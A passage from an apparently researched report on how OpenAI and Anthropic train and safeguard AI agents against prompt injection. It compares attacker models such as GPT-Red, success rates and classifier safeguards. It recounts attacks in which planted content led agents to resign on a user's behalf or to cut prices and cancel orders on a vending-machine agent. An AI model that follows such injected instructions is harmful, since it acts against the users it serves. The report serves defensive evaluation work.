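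The Utah team then trained WARD-2B further on the benchmark's own attack pages. After that, neither kind of agent was compromised on the fixed pages. But when the team replaced the attacks with legitimate notices, the retrained detector wrongly flagged 38.9% of them from screenshots alone and 76.7% with page elements, up from 1.1% in both cases. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, and an agent trained only on malicious dialogs could learn the same shortcut. The team reports no test in which the attacker adapted to the retrained detector.

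## How AI companies train their own agents against injected content

OpenAI and Anthropic also use reinforcement learning to make their commercial agents resist injections. Their models are much larger than those in most of the experiments so far, but they publish less about the training. They explain how they find attacks and how often attacks succeed, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the training.

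### Finding attacks to train on

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update to the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can view pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against this agent. This attacker model can send a draft to a simulator before submitting an injection, and the simulator returns the reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outside users, so its attacker has more information than real attackers do.

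OpenAI's attacker found one attack in which a planted email told the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, far longer than the training attempts in ARLAS and DMAST.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that still work. By December 2025 it had released one such version to all Atlas users. It published no failure rates from before or after, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

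Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a much larger attacker that OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6. Each round of its training works roughly as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender model, a place for the attack (usually the response from a tool) and a goal for the attacker, such as stealing an access key.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one.
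3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for it.
4. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task. The program then updates both models.

The rules limit GPT-Red to what a real attacker might control. It can change a single tool response or a few unprotected files, but it can't rewrite the user's instructions to the agent. It usually receives only the user's latest message and the content it is about to change.

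Unlike ARLAS, which prepared one agent for many past attackers, GPT-Red trains a single attacker against many defenders. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders that had different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight, many did not transfer.

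GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks against GPT-5.1 than the human competitors had. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office and takes orders over Slack. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

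Google's approach is harder to compare. ARLAS and DMAST describe adversarial training in detail, but they use small open models, so they don't establish how Google trains the Gemini models in its products. Google DeepMind researchers wrote about defending Gemini itself in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Wallace and colleagues group that paper with earlier work that either prompted a model to write attacks or trained an attacker on narrow goals in few environments.

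### Where the attacker can write

OpenAI built most of GPT-Red's environments from tasks it already used to train its models, letting the attacker change part of what the agent reads. The table lists the environments for injections.

| Environment | What the attacker can change | Form of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and research | The text of one website | Text |
| Email and calendar | A message body or event description | Text |
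| Function calling | The output of one tool | Text |
| Coding | Selected files or the output of one tool | Text |
| Search results and documents with images | One image, either added or replaced | Image |
| Computer use | A fixed region of a web page | Image |

The agent operates a graphical interface only in the computer-use environment. There it works from screenshots, as in Atlas, and the attacker controls an area such as a banner advertisement or a block of user comments. In the web-search environments, the attack reaches the agent as text or an image in the results, with no buttons to click.

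For visual attacks, GPT-Red uses an image generator and can submit only a finished picture. In one document task, it produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it. When an attack replaces an image the agent needs, the new image must preserve the facts required for the task. AnTrap has a similar rule that tasks must stay solvable.

A picture of a login form lacks the working password field that DMAST's attacker adds to the page. An agent can therefore learn to ignore instructions in a banner without ever practising on a form that accepts its input. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, and on attacks spread over several messages, than on other kinds of attack. So most of this very large training run provides little evidence about agents that click on a screen.

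### What the reward asks for

Wallace and colleagues want the defender to ignore malicious instructions and complete its original task. They check whether it does both, but they don't publish the reward values, so they might penalize a harmless failure as much as a leak, as in ARLAS, or less, as in CoER.

Anthropic gave a shorter description in its account of browser security for Claude Opus 4.5, a model it released in November 2025. During reinforcement learning, Claude encounters injections in simulated web content. Anthropic rewards it for identifying malicious instructions and refusing to follow them, even when they seem authoritative or urgent. Anthropic doesn't say in this account whether Claude must also finish the user's task, a requirement that would keep it from abandoning suspicious pages.

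Rewarding Claude for identifying an attack is nearly the opposite of DMAST's silent reasoning. GPT-5.6 also identifies attacks in several of the examples in *GPT-Red*, where it notes in its reasoning that a tool's output contains an injection, decides to ignore it and carries on with the task. These are selected turns and the attacks are text, but they show that a capable model can name an attack without being diverted by it. That weakens the case for silent reasoning, at least for large models. The user may still get no warning, because an agent can recognise an injection in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer.

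### Failures after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate a set of attacks and added them to GPT-5.6's ordinary RL training. It had done the same with earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2. This method is closer to PIPETTE's procedure than to live co-training.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks, datasets and a whole domain (coding) left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
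| New attacks by GPT-Red on the 2025 competition's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Attacks written by people for that competition | None succeeded |
| Chat messages that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row is the hardest test. For part of it, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They say noise in the scoring keeps any model from reaching 100% on some tests, so a score below 100% doesn't always mean that an attack succeeded.

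In the second row, the success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. These tests left out filters and other protections around the model, so the decline reflects changes in the models themselves. However, each new GPT model also differs from the last in its general abilities and other training. Measuring the effect of GPT-Red's attacks would require a version of GPT-5.6 trained without them, which OpenAI did not report.

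A smaller experiment gives better evidence that a trained attacker helps. The researchers trained a small GPT-5 model as a defender against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when trained against the self-play attacker. But the experiment involved no web pages or screens. The defender's task was to keep following a developer's instructions, such as never revealing a PIN, despite chat messages meant to override them.

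The result under 4% also comes from the attacker whose output GPT-5.6 had trained on, though the scenarios were new. As with CoER, an unrelated attacker might do better. A comparison that Anthropic published alongside Claude Opus 5 provides an outside check, using a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan with 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5.

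The 20.0% doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure, because the average success rate per attempt could be as low as 1.5%, if every attempt is equally likely to work, or as high as 20%, if the same few attacks work every time. Anthropic is also a competitor reporting on its own benchmark run. Still, an attacker on the web could realistically try 15 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly more vulnerable to such an attacker than the lowest single-attempt figures suggest.

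### The effect of filters

Both companies combine training with other protections. OpenAI says it used the Atlas attacks to improve both the model and its safeguards, including monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. The Atlas agent also asks the user to confirm some actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. Anthropic lists five protections for its Chrome extension: RL training, classifiers that scan what Claude reads, permissions, blocked sites and confirmation of risky actions such as downloads.

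OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together in the Atlas update, so readers can't tell from its account how much effect each had. Anthropic tested the two separately for the Chrome extension. Its attacker combined injection techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, out of those Claude encountered.

| Model | Model only | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
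|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards, mainly better classifiers and a better way of steering Claude once a classifier detects something, stopped at least 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone. Changing the model made less difference. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 had 42% fewer failures than Sonnet 4.5, which did no better than Sonnet 4. Even the weakest model in the table did much better with the new safeguards than Opus 4.5 did without any.

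The first column reflects every difference between the models, including size and general skill, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training on injections. Counting only attacks that Claude encountered does rule out poor navigation as an explanation. The percentages are per attack, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in a given environment could be much higher.

Safeguards also lowered the attack success rate for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In a browser test, The Space Lab reports a 3.70% attack success rate for the model alone with reasoning turned on. With the safeguards of its "auto mode", no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. These safeguards check what Claude reads for injections and use a separate classifier to review risky actions before they happen. Zero successes in 129 scenarios can't rule out a true rate of around 2%, even if the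 scenarios are typical of what users meet. The result therefore doesn't establish that Opus 5 has solved the problem in the browser, as The Decoder's headline suggested it might have.

Anthropic wrote of its 2025 results that even a 1% attack success rate is a meaningful risk and that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection". OpenAI compared injections to scams and said they were "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises people to keep the Atlas agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and to give it specific tasks. RedTeamCUA's results support giving specific tasks. Wallace and colleagues, writing seven months after the Atlas update, still considered robustness far from solved.

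### Why screens remain a weak point

Graphical interfaces have been harder to protect than coding environments. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. None of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, but attacks were much more successful on a graphical interface with extended reasoning.

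| Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |

The safeguards helped far less here than in the Chrome test, and a persistent attacker could usually get past both the model and its safeguards. The two tests used different attacks, environments and counting methods, so comparing them doesn't show that classifiers work worse on a desktop than in a browser.

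Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 as an agent were in resisting injections in coding, computer use and browser use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test.

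At least one recent model still seems more vulnerable to injected content in graphical interfaces than elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick and repetitive work, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use. Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

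Results for the same models show that resisting injections is a different skill from refusing harmful requests, so a developer can't use one rate to estimate the other. This distinction also complicated the SEAgent results. Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of malicious user requests in computer-use tests, a higher rate than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 was more resistant to injections on Gray Swan.

### Fake dialogs and clean training

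Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says whether it trains its agents on fake dialogs, fake login forms or misleading buttons. Anthropic says its classifiers look for "deceptive UI elements", but it describes the training only as injections in simulated web content. The simulated pages could easily include a false session-expiry notice, or they could consist mostly of articles and emails with planted commands. OpenAI says visual attacks on computer-use agents can be placed in advertisements and comment blocks.

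Most of the published tests measure only whether the agent follows malicious instructions, but the Utah pop-ups worked without any suspicious text. A low injection rate for GPT-5.6 or Opus 5 therefore can't replace a test with deceptive notices.

The companies also haven't published a comparison with agents trained only on ordinary tasks. Both train their agents on large numbers of these tasks and add injections. Without the comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the ordinary tasks made the agents more susceptible and the adversarial training reversed that effect, or whether the ordinary tasks were already helping. OpenAI could give the small model from its self-play experiment the same amount of ordinary RL on browser tasks, with and without an attacker, and test both versions on the same pages. This wouldn't require training a second GPT-5.6.
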